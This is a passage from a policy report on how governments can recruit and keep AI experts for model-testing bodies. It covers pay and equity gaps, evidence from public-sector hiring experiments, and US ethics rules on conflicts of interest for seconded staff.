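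None of these adverts gives a value for the equity, which is often a large part of the package. Staff surveys do, but they are less reliable. Levels.fyi's *Anthropic Salaries*, which collects reports from current and former employees, listed total yearly pay in March 2026 from about $199,000 for a trust and safety job to about $759,000 for a software engineer. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries* splits the total for a senior engineer into $320,000 of salary and $250,000 of stock a year. This split is only a rough guide, because the figures come from employees who chose to report them and the two parts add up to slightly more than the total given. Such surveys usually count shares at their value when the company offered them, which can be a small fraction of what they are worth now for someone who joined two years before the company's value rose sharply.

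Company accounts cover all staff, including those who don't fill in surveys. Anthropic's prospectus put its staff costs at $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that this is $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Staff costs were similarly high in the first half of the year, at $3.152 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, the AI Security Institute's annual funding of £66 million would cover Anthropic's staff costs for less than five days.

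The typical technical package is probably in the mid-to-high hundreds of thousands of dollars, counting shares at their value when granted. The $1.3 million figure is a poor guide to what a mid-level researcher earns. It is an average over all staff, so a few very large equity awards can raise it far above the typical package, and it may include employer costs that employees never receive as pay.

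The offers that make the news are much larger. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. Transformer refers to packages in the hundreds of millions. Only a handful of people get such offers, and reports rarely show how much of the money depends on staying for years or on the share price, so these figures are little help in estimating what a public body would have to pay an ordinary tester. According to Built In, Anthropic sets pay by level and avoids bidding wars, which limits unusually high offers.

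Ordinary pay packages are also rising, fast enough that figures from 2025 may already be too low. Walker reports in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers rose by more than 30% in 12 months.

### Two years at the British institute

Suppose a mid-level safety researcher in London leaves an AI company for two years at the AI Security Institute. How much she loses depends heavily on what happens to her unvested shares. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

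- **Company salary:** £315,000 a year, the middle of Anthropic's advertised range for alignment researchers.
- **Institute salary:** £110,000 a year, the middle of level 5. Neither employer gives her a raise.
- **Equity:** she has two years left on her grant, with an equal number of shares vesting at the end of each year. Each year's shares are worth £187,500 on the day she leaves, about the $250,000 that InterviewPal reports for a senior engineer. She would have received no new grants or bonuses.
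- **Share price:** it rises 20% a year. This is a guess.
- **Pension:** the institute contributes £17,851 a year and the company £10,000. The company's figure is also a guess, but British tax rules give people with such high incomes little reason to want more. The calculation ignores her own contributions.
- **Tax:** she pays income tax and National Insurance at 2025–26 rates, and the shares count as income when they vest. Pension contributions count in full, although she will pay tax on the pension later.

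The table compares her loss over the two years if she resigns and forfeits her unvested shares with her loss if she goes on a secondment that lets them keep vesting.

| | Forfeits equity, before tax | Forfeits equity, after tax | Keeps equity, before tax | Keeps equity, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower salary | £410,000 | £212,750 | £410,000 | £217,300 |
| Unvested shares at today's price | £375,000 | £198,750 | – | – |
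| Growth of those shares | £120,000 | £63,600 | – | – |
| Better pension | −£15,700 | −£15,700 | −£15,700 | −£15,700 |
| **Total loss** | **£889,300** | **£459,400** | **£394,300** | **£201,600** |

Her after-tax salary loss is slightly larger if she keeps the equity, because the vesting shares push her institute salary into higher tax bands.

Keeping the equity cuts her loss by more than half, at no cost to the institute. She would still take home about £109,000 a year less in salary, but shares worth £225,000 before tax would vest in the first year and £270,000 in the second. If she forfeits the shares, she lives on about £72,000 a year after tax. Most people in London could live comfortably on that, but perhaps not someone who took out a mortgage based on an AI company's salary.

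Over two years, the institute's higher pension contribution offsets less than 2% of her total pre-tax loss if she forfeits the equity, and about 4% if she keeps it. Public employers often point to their pensions when candidates ask about pay, which may be reasonable for someone staying 20 years.

Her company salary has a moderate effect on how much she loses. At £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range, she loses £779,300 before tax if she forfeits the equity and £284,300 if she keeps it. At £370,000, the top of the range, she loses £999,300 and £504,300 respectively.

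The share price matters more. If it doubled each year, forfeiting would cost her about £1.5 million before tax. If it fell by 30% a year, the cost would be about £617,000. Growth is relevant because a researcher who has watched her shares multiply will probably expect them to rise further, and she will decide whether to go based on her own expectation. There is still a case for leaving growth out, since today's price already reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong in either direction.

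The cost of resigning also depends on when she leaves. If she had three years left on her grant, she would lose all three years of shares, even though she planned to be away for only two. Companies commonly have a one-year "cliff" before which nothing vests, so someone who leaves after eight months gets no shares. Walker reports that OpenAI has dropped its cliff, which makes leaving early less costly there.

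The calculation also leaves out some losses, such as a promotion or more shares that her company might have given her. According to Built In, Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. A researcher who meant to donate shares would probably lose the match on any she forfeited. But a company may pay more to rehire someone with two years of government experience, though nobody can reliably estimate how much in advance.

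### How Anthropic's listing changes the calculation

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the listing price, the average option was worth about $80. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million per employee.

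That average is misleading too. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If so, the median employee has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. These estimates come from a model of who joined when, and none of the published totals separates vested shares from unvested ones, which is the most important distinction for someone deciding whether to leave.

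An employee with $10 million in vested shares can easily afford public service. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and Fore reports that another 35% can be sold after the company announces its 2026 results. Selling the first 10% would bring this employee $1 million before tax, nearly twice the two-year salary loss in the London example. She also needn't stay at the company to sell the rest. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that the first-day allowance covered both current and former employees.

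Unvested shares discourage people from leaving, even those who also hold many vested shares. Suppose Anthropic had granted a researcher $250,000 of shares a year for four years when each share was worth $2.91. That would be about 86,000 shares a year, worth $7.1 million at the listing price. Halfway through the grant, she would have about $14 million in vested shares and another $14 million still to come. She could afford to work for the government for nothing, but resigning to do it would cost her $14 million, too much for any plausible public salary to make a noticeable difference to her decision.

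Rotation therefore costs the least for early employees whose big grants have fully vested. They can also be very useful to an oversight body because they know how the company developed its methods. Recent recruits whose shares haven't yet risen much also lose fairly little, although they have no fortune to live on. People partway through a grant that has multiplied in value have the most to lose. An oversight body that wants them will probably need their company to let the shares keep vesting, or at least to pause the grant until they return.

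The shares could also fall. They opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and ended the second at $88.30. By 4 December, according to Fortune, they were about 45% above the listing price. If the London researcher's unvested shares were worth £375,000 at the listing price, they would have been worth about £399,000 after two days of trading and £544,000 two weeks later. Any scheme to compensate her would have to choose a date on which to value the shares. Pau notes in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, dropped sharply in the six months after it listed, which hurt employees who had held on to them.

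On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). It is too early to tell whether they will, since most of their stock was still locked up in early December. If many leave, governments will have a better chance of recruiting them than before, but so will start-ups, which can offer them a new grant of shares.

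## Whether better pay brings experts in

Some people conclude from a pay gap this large that public oversight of advanced AI cannot work. Their argument is:

1. AI experts go where the pay is highest.
2. Governments cannot match what AI companies pay.
3. Therefore governments cannot staff technical oversight.

Some experts have already left AI companies for government jobs, so not all of them go where the pay is highest. Most probably do, but an oversight body needs only a small fraction of experts. A body with 100 technical staff on two-year terms has to recruit about 50 people a year. If 10,000 people in the world could do the work, which is a guess, one in 200 of them would have to accept each year.

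Fewer people know from the inside how companies train their best models. If there are 1,000 of them and the body wants 20 a year, it needs to recruit one in 50 each year, and other governments are recruiting from the same group. A higher salary could help a lot, depending on how many more people it attracts and what sort of people they are. Economists have tested both effects in public recruitment, though for much lower-level jobs.

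### Three field experiments

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment with a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's most deprived and violent areas. The programme advertised in 106 places. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and the other 41 a salary of 3,750 pesos. Applicants sat a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

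The higher salary attracted better candidates. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored higher on the intelligence test. They also scored higher on public service motivation, so the extra money had not attracted people who cared less about the work. The number of applicants per site rose by 26%, although that difference was not statistically significant. Job offers at the higher salary were 35% more likely to fill the post, partly because recruiters could more easily reach those candidates again weeks after the exam. The researchers estimate that a 1% increase in pay raised the supply of recruits by about 2%.

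A recruiter can also offer better career prospects. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested the effect of advertising them when Zambia's government was creating a new community health worker job. Recruitment posters emphasised the chance of becoming a nurse or clinical officer in half of the 48 districts, and serving the community in the other half. None mentioned pay. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied rather than what they hoped to gain.

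The career posters drew applicants who were more able on average but less concerned with helping others. Those hired, however, were more able and just as public-spirited. The selection panels mostly chose the ablest candidates, who cared about the work whichever poster they had seen. Ashraf and colleagues plausibly suggest that very able people have good alternatives, so they apply for a modest public job only if they care about it. Recruits from the career-poster districts made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children under five was 25% lower in the communities they served. Hardly any recruits from either group used the career ladder, and by 2019 only 5 of the original 307 had applied for higher-level training.

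Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, got a less encouraging result in Uganda. BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting village health promoters, who visit households and sell goods such as soap and salt for a small profit. Existing promoters' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise the same job with different figures. Some women saw a leaflet that mentioned earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000. The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

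But the high figure put off some of the best candidates. In an earlier version of the study, part of Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), women who had volunteered in health work were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the high figure than the low one. The recruits the high figure attracted gave 55% less when invited to donate to a health charity, and they were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. The promoters who cared most about helping others tended to do the job better. The job was new to these villages, and women seem to have taken the high figure as a sign that the work was mainly selling. BRAC now plays down the earnings when it recruits.

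Disappointment probably caused some of the extra quitting, since the women who had read about 200,000 shillings were no more likely to earn it than the others. But it doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the difference in quitting shrank by 40% once Deserranno accounted for how public-spirited the recruits were.

### How far the results apply to AI researchers

The size of the pay gap matters more than the difference between village work and AI research. In Mexico, the lower offer was 88% of the average applicant's previous pay, and the higher offer was 117%. The AI Security Institute would pay the London researcher in the earlier example 35% of her company salary, or 22% of her company pay if her equity counts. A raise of one-third, as in Mexico, would take her institute salary from £110,000 to about £147,000, still less than half of her company salary. Raising pay from just below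 the going rate to just above it can change many people's decisions, but raising it from about a third of the going rate to just under half probably changes fewer.

The people in the experiments also had less to give up than the London researcher, who would be leaving one of the best-paid jobs in the country. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and more than half of the Zambians with the right qualifications had no paid work.

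So moderately higher pay would probably attract mainly people from outside the leading AI companies. A security engineer at the Alan Turing Institute, for example, would already get a large pay rise by moving to the AI Security Institute. The Mexican result suggests that even higher pay would attract more of these people, and more capable ones, though they would lack inside knowledge of the companies.

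The explanation from Zambia probably applies more strongly to AI than to health work. Someone who gives up £400,000 a year to test models for the government presumably thinks the work is important. Low pay therefore selects for motivation, but it also excludes equally motivated people who have a large mortgage or relatives to support.

The Ugandan result should worry an established oversight body less than a new one, because it depends on applicants knowing little about the job. AI researchers can read the British institute's publications or talk to its staff, so a higher salary is unlikely to make them think its work is commercial. A new body that few people have heard of would do well to describe the work first in its advertisements.

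### How far governments can raise pay

The British institute already pays far more than the normal civil service rate. Its technical allowance makes up nearly half of the top salary. The allowance is ordinary pay rather than an expenses budget, according to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

The institute also has an exemption that helps it hire quickly. British civil service jobs normally go to open competition, but the law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute explained in 2024 that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission responded by approving whole classes of jobs in advance, within set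 limits, so the institute can fill them without an open competition for each one. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews.

The commission first exempted a small number of the institute's posts from open competition, and raised the number as the institute's reporting improved. It has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies. The commission presents these exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so they suit rotation well. They also risk favouritism, which open competition exists to prevent. The people who have worked on the most advanced models belong to a small field in which many know each other, and an institute full of one company's alumni could easily keep hiring their friends. The commission monitors these appointments and publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

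US agencies can sometimes pay more than the normal federal salary cap of $197,200. Under section 5377 of Title 5 of the US Code, an agency can ask the Office of Personnel Management for "critical pay" when a post needs an extremely high level of expertise and is critical to an important mission. The salary can then reach the top rate for cabinet-level officials, roughly $250,000, or go higher if the president approves it in writing. The law allows at most 800 such posts across the government at one time. The AI testing centre is small enough for that limit not to be a problem, but an extra $50,000 or so would not close a gap of several hundred thousand dollars.

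Congress let the main American banking regulators set their own pay scales in 1989, and in 2002 gave similar freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Some of the banking regulators also charge fees to the banks they supervise, which helps them pay higher salaries. Congress could do the same for an AI oversight body, but it would have to pass a new law, and the AI testing centre doesn't yet have a permanent leader who could request one.

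Separate pay scales don't guarantee good recruitment. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012), Philippon and Reshef compared the pay of top finance executives with the highest salaries of regulators who were not political appointees. The executives earned 10 times as much in 1980 and more than 60 times as much in 2005, or 40 times without bonuses. Philippon and Reshef conclude that regulators could not attract and keep highly skilled financial workers, and suggest this as a possible reason for the regulatory failures before the financial crisis.

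The growth of that gap is weak evidence about ordinary recruitment. Philippon and Reshef infer the regulators' difficulties from pay and don't examine whom they hired or lost. They also measure top regulators' pay by the salary scale for senior federal officials, but the SEC had its own, more generous scale by 2005, so the gap at the SEC was probably somewhat smaller than they estimate. Above all, few bank examiners are choosing between their job and running a bank. The average finance worker in 2006 earned about 50% more than workers with similar education in other industries, and up to half of that premium may have compensated for riskier earnings.

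On those figures, the pay gap in AI is wider than most financial regulators faced. Including equity, the London researcher's company pays her about 4.6 times what the institute would. But pay gaps can shrink. Finance workers earned no more than similarly educated people elsewhere until about 1990, and a fall in AI companies' share prices would quickly make public salaries more competitive.

A rich government could afford to match most AI salaries. Paying 100 testers £500,000 each would cost £50 million a year, compared with £11 million at £110,000 each. The extra £39 million is more than half of the British institute's annual budget but a very small part of government spending. The main obstacle is political, because the testers would earn far more than the prime minister, and officials with equally difficult jobs elsewhere would ask why the testers were paid so much.

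Matching salaries still would not replace unvested shares that have multiplied in value, like the $14 million in the earlier Anthropic example. Governments therefore can't match the pay of some of the people they most want, but they could match it for the rest and choose not to.

### Hiring for less in London and Brussels

The British institute is the clearest evidence that a government can staff technical oversight without matching industry pay. Petropoulos and Reddel report in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that less than three months after its founding, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years' combined technical experience at leading AI companies. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The number of technical staff has since passed 100.

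But it is hard to tell from a headcount which skills are missing. The institute could fill 100 posts and still lack the five people who would know where to look for a problem in a company's latest training run.

The EU AI Office has found hiring harder, and low pay is only one of the reasons. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that recruitment took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Candidates had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, pointed out that the pool of European AI experts is already small. Many of the most sought-after move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. By contrast, the British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors visas.

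The Office was slow to fill the post of lead scientific adviser, who would lead its scientific approach to general-purpose models. The Commission advertised the post in late 2024. In May 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had received dozens of applications but had not chosen anyone. The post was still empty that autumn, after the rules for general-purpose models had taken effect, and the AI safety unit also had no head.

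Dozens of people were therefore willing to consider the job at the advertised pay. Perhaps none of them was good enough, and better candidates might have applied if the pay had been higher. But the Commission had also narrowed its choice by preferring a European. EU rules allow it to hire people from elsewhere in some circumstances. In 2023 it appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, but she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president. Officials may have preferred a European this time to avoid another backlash.

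The British institute pays more than the EU AI Office, but it also hires faster and from more countries, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of pay. The institute also started with £100 million, while the EU AI Office had €46.5 million. The EU AI Office has still recruited some strong people. Its safety unit's early staff included Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to the British institute in 2025, so the two bodies are to some extent competing for the same people.

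Faster hiring might be the cheapest improvement the EU AI Office could make, since higher pay would only partly prevent it from losing candidates who tire of waiting. Jennifer Anastasoff makes a similar point in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. She runs the Tech Talent Project, an American group that helps governments recruit technologists, and asks whether an agency could hire an interested candidate within two months. About 11,000 technologists have told her group they are interested in government work. Many fewer would accept a particular job at a given salary, but agencies don't learn how many if they take half a year to make an offer.

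### Who stays

Hiring figures can hide a retention problem. The British institute has to replace 25 of its 100 technical staff a year if they stay for four years on average, but about 67 if they stay for 18 months. The most experienced may be the first to get other offers. There seems to be no public figure for how many leave each year or how many of those go to AI companies. The available evidence comes from cases of well-known individuals, who may not be typical.

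Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, left in 2026 after about two years. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit research organisation. He calls the institute his favourite job so far and is staying on as an adviser. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Yarin Gal has also left his post as a research director.

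Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, has stayed at the institute, and in September 2026 she became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). These four cases don't suggest that experts are returning quickly to the AI companies, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

The institute's top management has changed more often. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over from Oliver Ilott as interim director. By the end of November 2026, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Pay at AI companies probably doesn't explain these changes, but the changes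 do affect continuity, because a tester on a two-year term could easily serve under two or three heads.

Departures from the US government are even harder to interpret. According to MeriTalk, a research group at the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, reported losing 63 employees in 2025 who had worked at least partly on AI. The administration was pushing technology staff out of government that year, so many of the 63 may not have left for better pay.

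Irving's departure after two years would be a serious loss in a permanent job, but two years is a normal term for a rotating expert, and the host body can line up a successor in advance.

### Why experts accept less

Irving's *Why I joined AISI* is the most detailed account available from a senior researcher of the decision to join. Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues that technical safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments could help companies coordinate on safer decisions. Few senior researchers were working close to policy, so he expected one more to make a larger difference there than on a company's safety team. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice.

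Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work at a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He thought the benefits often outweighed this risk, but it made him uncomfortable and he was relieved to leave it behind. An AI company can't easily remove that discomfort by paying more. This may give public bodies an advantage, but only with researchers who worry about AI.

The institute published Irving's essay to attract applicants, and his farewell essay also asks readers to take his old job, so he is unlikely to have dwelt on the disadvantages in either. But he gave much the same reasons in the farewell essay as he had when he joined, and by then he had less need to please his employer.

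Access to unreleased models is a weaker attraction than it used to be. The UK AI Security Institute's careers page offers researchers access to several leading models before release, which few universities can offer. But companies provide that access voluntarily. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time in September 2026, with Claude Mythos 5.1. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. If this continues, researchers who want to work on the newest models will have one less reason to join.

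Whatever oversight bodies pay, people inside AI companies have better access to models. They use them months before the public does, as Frazier and Bharat Chandar point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026). The two academics chose to stay at their universities, so pay doesn't decide the matter for everyone, but they have watched friends and colleagues leave for AI companies.

Computing power is similar. The British institute has a generous share of public computing facilities by academic standards, but some research needs a company's resources. Irving's examples are experiments that need reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at full scale, or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models. Before he joined, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do was of this kind, a view he calls a mistake in *Reflections on AISI*. He now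 thinks company safety teams use a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that outside researchers can try others.

Freedom to publish is perhaps the easiest of these attractions for a government to provide because it costs very little, although some results on dangerous capabilities have to stay secret. The institute offers researchers the chance to publish and to pursue ideas without pressure to build a product. Publishing matters a lot to someone who may want an academic job later, and it helps a rotating expert show future employers what she has done. The American testing centre no longer publishes its research, so it has given up one of the few advantages it had over the AI companies.

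Interest in public service seems to be growing among younger people. The NobleReach Foundation, which places early-career technologists in American public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first year, then 1,300 and 3,000 applicants in the next two, according to MeriTalk. Early-career technologists have smaller salaries to give up and usually don't hold large grants of unvested shares. An oversight body could fill many of its posts with them if it has enough senior people to train them.

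### Contractors and shared teams

An oversight body can also buy expertise without hiring anyone. Contractors' fees usually come from a different budget from salaries, so civil service pay scales don't limit them. A specialist who charges £2,000 a day for 20 days costs £40,000, which is easier to defend than a £440,000 salary, even though the daily rate is about the same. The British institute already uses some consulting contracts. Contractors suit narrow, well-defined jobs, such as building a test for one type of cyberattack or checking whether a model's answers about a pathogen would work.

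Contractors are less suitable for an oversight body's main work. The body's own staff still have to decide what to test, write the contract and judge the quality of the results. The EU AI Office could pay an outside firm to evaluate a model, but its officials would have to decide whether the model's developer had broken the law. Contractors also take much of what they learn with them when the job ends. And because few organisations can test advanced models, a contractor may well have AI companies among its other clients. It would then have a reason to avoid upsetting them, much like a seconded expert who hopes to return to one.

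The French government created PEReN, a shared technical unit, in 2020 to help with digital regulation. Its data scientists and engineers work for several regulators, including those for competition, data protection and broadcasting, but it has no regulatory powers of its own. PEReN is also part of INESIA, the group of public bodies through which France evaluates advanced AI.

A shared unit makes better use of scarce experts. Suppose five regulators each need an expert in model training for ten weeks a year. None of them could justify a full-time post, and an expert who took one would be bored for most of the year. A shared unit could hire one person to do all five jobs, and she would have colleagues with similar skills. It would also need fewer recruits in total, which matters when only a small fraction of experts will work for public pay.

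But a shared unit would normally pay civil service salaries too, so it would find each expert just as hard to recruit. The regulators it serves may all need the same expert in the week a new model comes out, and someone has to decide who waits. If she leaves, all of them lose her at once. A shared unit therefore works best for tasks that can wait a few weeks, while a body that tests models on a company's release schedule needs at least some experts of its own.

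## Ties to the home employer and conflicts of interest

Experts who come from AI companies often still have ties to them. Some of these ties are much easier to remove than others, though people tend to call them all conflicts of interest. Suppose the San Francisco engineer now tests models at the US AI testing centre.

- She may have a financial interest in her company, most likely through shares. If a bad test result delays a product and the share price falls, she loses money.
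- The company may pay her for her government work, for example by continuing her salary.
- She may expect to return to a job there. This could influence her even if she owned no shares, because her next manager may remember an awkward test report.
- She may simply have worked there. She probably still has friends at the company and opinions about its methods, but her decisions in government won't make her richer or poorer.

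A seconded expert can sell her shares, and the company can stop paying her, but she can't change where she used to work. One US federal criminal statute covers financial interests and prospective jobs, and another covers outside pay. Neither covers past employment by itself.

### Matters that affect an official's own finances

*Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for a federal official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Taking part includes investigating, recommending and giving advice, so an engineer who runs the tests and recommends changes has taken part even though the testing centre can't ban a model.

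The financial interests of some other people and organisations count as the official's own. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a plain-language summary of the statute, lists her spouse, her minor children, any organisation that employs her, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has an arrangement for future employment.

If our engineer is on unpaid leave, her company is still her employer, and employers are on that list, so its financial interests count as hers even if she owns no shares in it. The same is true if she has resigned but the company has promised to take her back, because that promise is an arrangement about future employment. To avoid having a conflict under section 208 over her old company, she has to resign, own no shares in it and have no promise of a job there.

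She must stand aside from a matter only if it would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions, Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2016). Even then, a regulation may exempt a small interest, or the official who appointed her may grant a waiver. To do so, the official must decide in writing, before she starts work on the matter, that her interest isn't large enough to affect her integrity. Members of the public can ask for a copy of the waiver.

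A milder rule covers past employment. For a year after leaving a company, a federal official normally stays out of matters in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. Her agency can authorise her to take part anyway, and breaking the rule is a disciplinary matter rather than a crime.

### Outside pay for government work

Section 209 of the same code makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to accept a salary, or an addition to her salary, from outside the government as compensation for her government work. The payer commits a crime too. State and local governments may contribute, and the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains several other exceptions. The most relevant ones cover:

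- officials who serve without pay, and part-time special government employees;
- company employees whom an agency borrows under one particular exchange law;
- military reservists on certain kinds of active duty, whose civilian employers may keep paying them;
- pension, insurance, profit-sharing and stock bonus plans that a former employer maintains.

These exceptions depend on the form of service, which has little to do with how much influence a company could gain. A special government employee who tests models two days a week can receive a full salary from a company, while a full-time colleague who does the same work commits a crime if she accepts a small monthly supplement from one.

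Courts haven't given agencies much guidance. OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209* counts 63 court decisions that have applied the statute since Congress passed it in 1962, about one a year, though its collection is thin for recent years. Agencies therefore rely heavily on the Justice Department's opinions.

### The Justice Department's opinion of March 2026

Shares that vest during government service are a hard case because the company promised them earlier, for work at the company, but the employee receives them while working for the government. OPM asked whether Tech Force members on leave from their companies would break section 209 if their shares kept vesting. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on 3 March, in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), that in general they would not.

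The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, based its analysis on a hypothetical employee of "Company A", a large, publicly traded technology company with a varied business and several government contracts. In December 2024, before anyone had discussed government service, Company A awarded the employee restricted stock units, which become shares as they vest. The units vest in equal quarterly portions over three years, and the only condition is that the employee stays with the company. In January 2026 the employee took unpaid leave and began a 12-month job at an agency that buys from Company A. If the award were for 1,200 shares, 400 would vest during that year.

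A payment breaks section 209 only if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government work. The office looks at six factors to decide whether there is one:

1. whether the agency and the company have substantial dealings with each other;
2. whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf;
3. whether the company has said that it means to pay for government service;
4. whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
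5. whether people who don't work for the government would get the same payments;
6. whether the company distributes the payments on a basis unrelated to government service.

OPM had asked the office to assume that the employee would stand aside from any matter affecting Company A. The employee would have a GS-14 job, one grade below the top of the main federal pay scale, and would work on a specific technology project without making policy. Such a person could do little for Company A, so the company's contracts with the agency mattered less. Company A would also state that it wasn't paying for government service, but the office gave this little weight because a company that was doing so would be unlikely to admit it.

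How the company treats other staff on leave mattered more. If employees who took leave to teach or help a start-up also kept vesting their shares, the vesting is probably not payment for government service. A company that grants leave only for personal reasons, such as illness or a new baby, has a weaker case, but the office decided that this alone wouldn't settle the matter. It was more worried about special treatment. If employees on "civic leave" kept their company health insurance for 13 months and employees on leave for other jobs did not, the insurance might break the law even though the vesting was fine.

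The timing of an award also matters. Company A fixed the number of shares and the schedule before government service came up, so it had no decision left to make. A new award during the year in government could be illegal, and the office declined to say how it would treat a discretionary award made shortly before or after the company nominated someone for Tech Force. It advised OPM to have companies make any discretionary awards before they start choosing nominees.

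The most doubtful step is describing these shares as already "earned". If the employee had earned them outright in December 2024, the shares wouldn't depend on their staying with the company until 2027. They are partly a payment for staying, and the opinion itself describes them as a way to retain staff. A company that lets them vest during a year of unpaid leave is giving the employee something of value and getting no work in return. The office answers that the company does the same for everyone on leave. That is a reasonable answer under section 209, where the test is what the payment is for, but the employee is no less dependent on the company.

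### How well a model evaluator fits the assumptions

A footnote extends the opinion's reasoning beyond Tech Force to anyone in a similar situation, so an engineer on leave to the AI testing centre could try to rely on it. But her situation would differ from the hypothetical employee's in several ways.

The testing centre is small and deals constantly with a handful of companies. The office cites an earlier case in which a government employee on leave from Stanford University kept a discounted mortgage. It helped that Stanford was one of 3,000 contractors and not among the 100 largest, whereas every leading AI company would be near the top of the testing centre's list. The office also warned that a contract could be a problem if it was large relative to a small agency's budget or the company's revenue.

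An evaluator can also affect a company's business much more than someone modernising tax software can, even at the same grade. A presidential order gives the government up to 30 days to test a model before its broad release. In its analysis of the order, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a weakness is. A delay can be expensive. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Commerce Department decision that forced Anthropic to disable a model for two weeks.

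Company A's varied business doesn't match an AI company's either. A cloud provider with thousands of products would lose little from one bad test result, but a company that sells little besides access to its models might lose a large part of its revenue. The office also left out start-ups, whose stock policies are less settled, and senior executives, whose pay is more complicated. Anthropic was still unlisted when the office wrote the opinion, so even a very large AI company may not have fitted the example.

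The example doesn't fit Tech Force perfectly. OPM told the Justice Department that its typical recruit would be young and relatively inexperienced. But according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, an OPM spokesperson later said that the department's decision would mostly help the 100 or more managers from partner companies. Most of the early-career recruits have no employer to take leave from.

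Our engineer would probably still comply with section 209 if her company awarded her shares on a standard schedule and treated all types of leave the same way, since those facts don't depend on what she does in government. But the opinion assumes recusal, which would be a far bigger loss for a testing centre than for most agencies.

### Twelve evaluators from four companies

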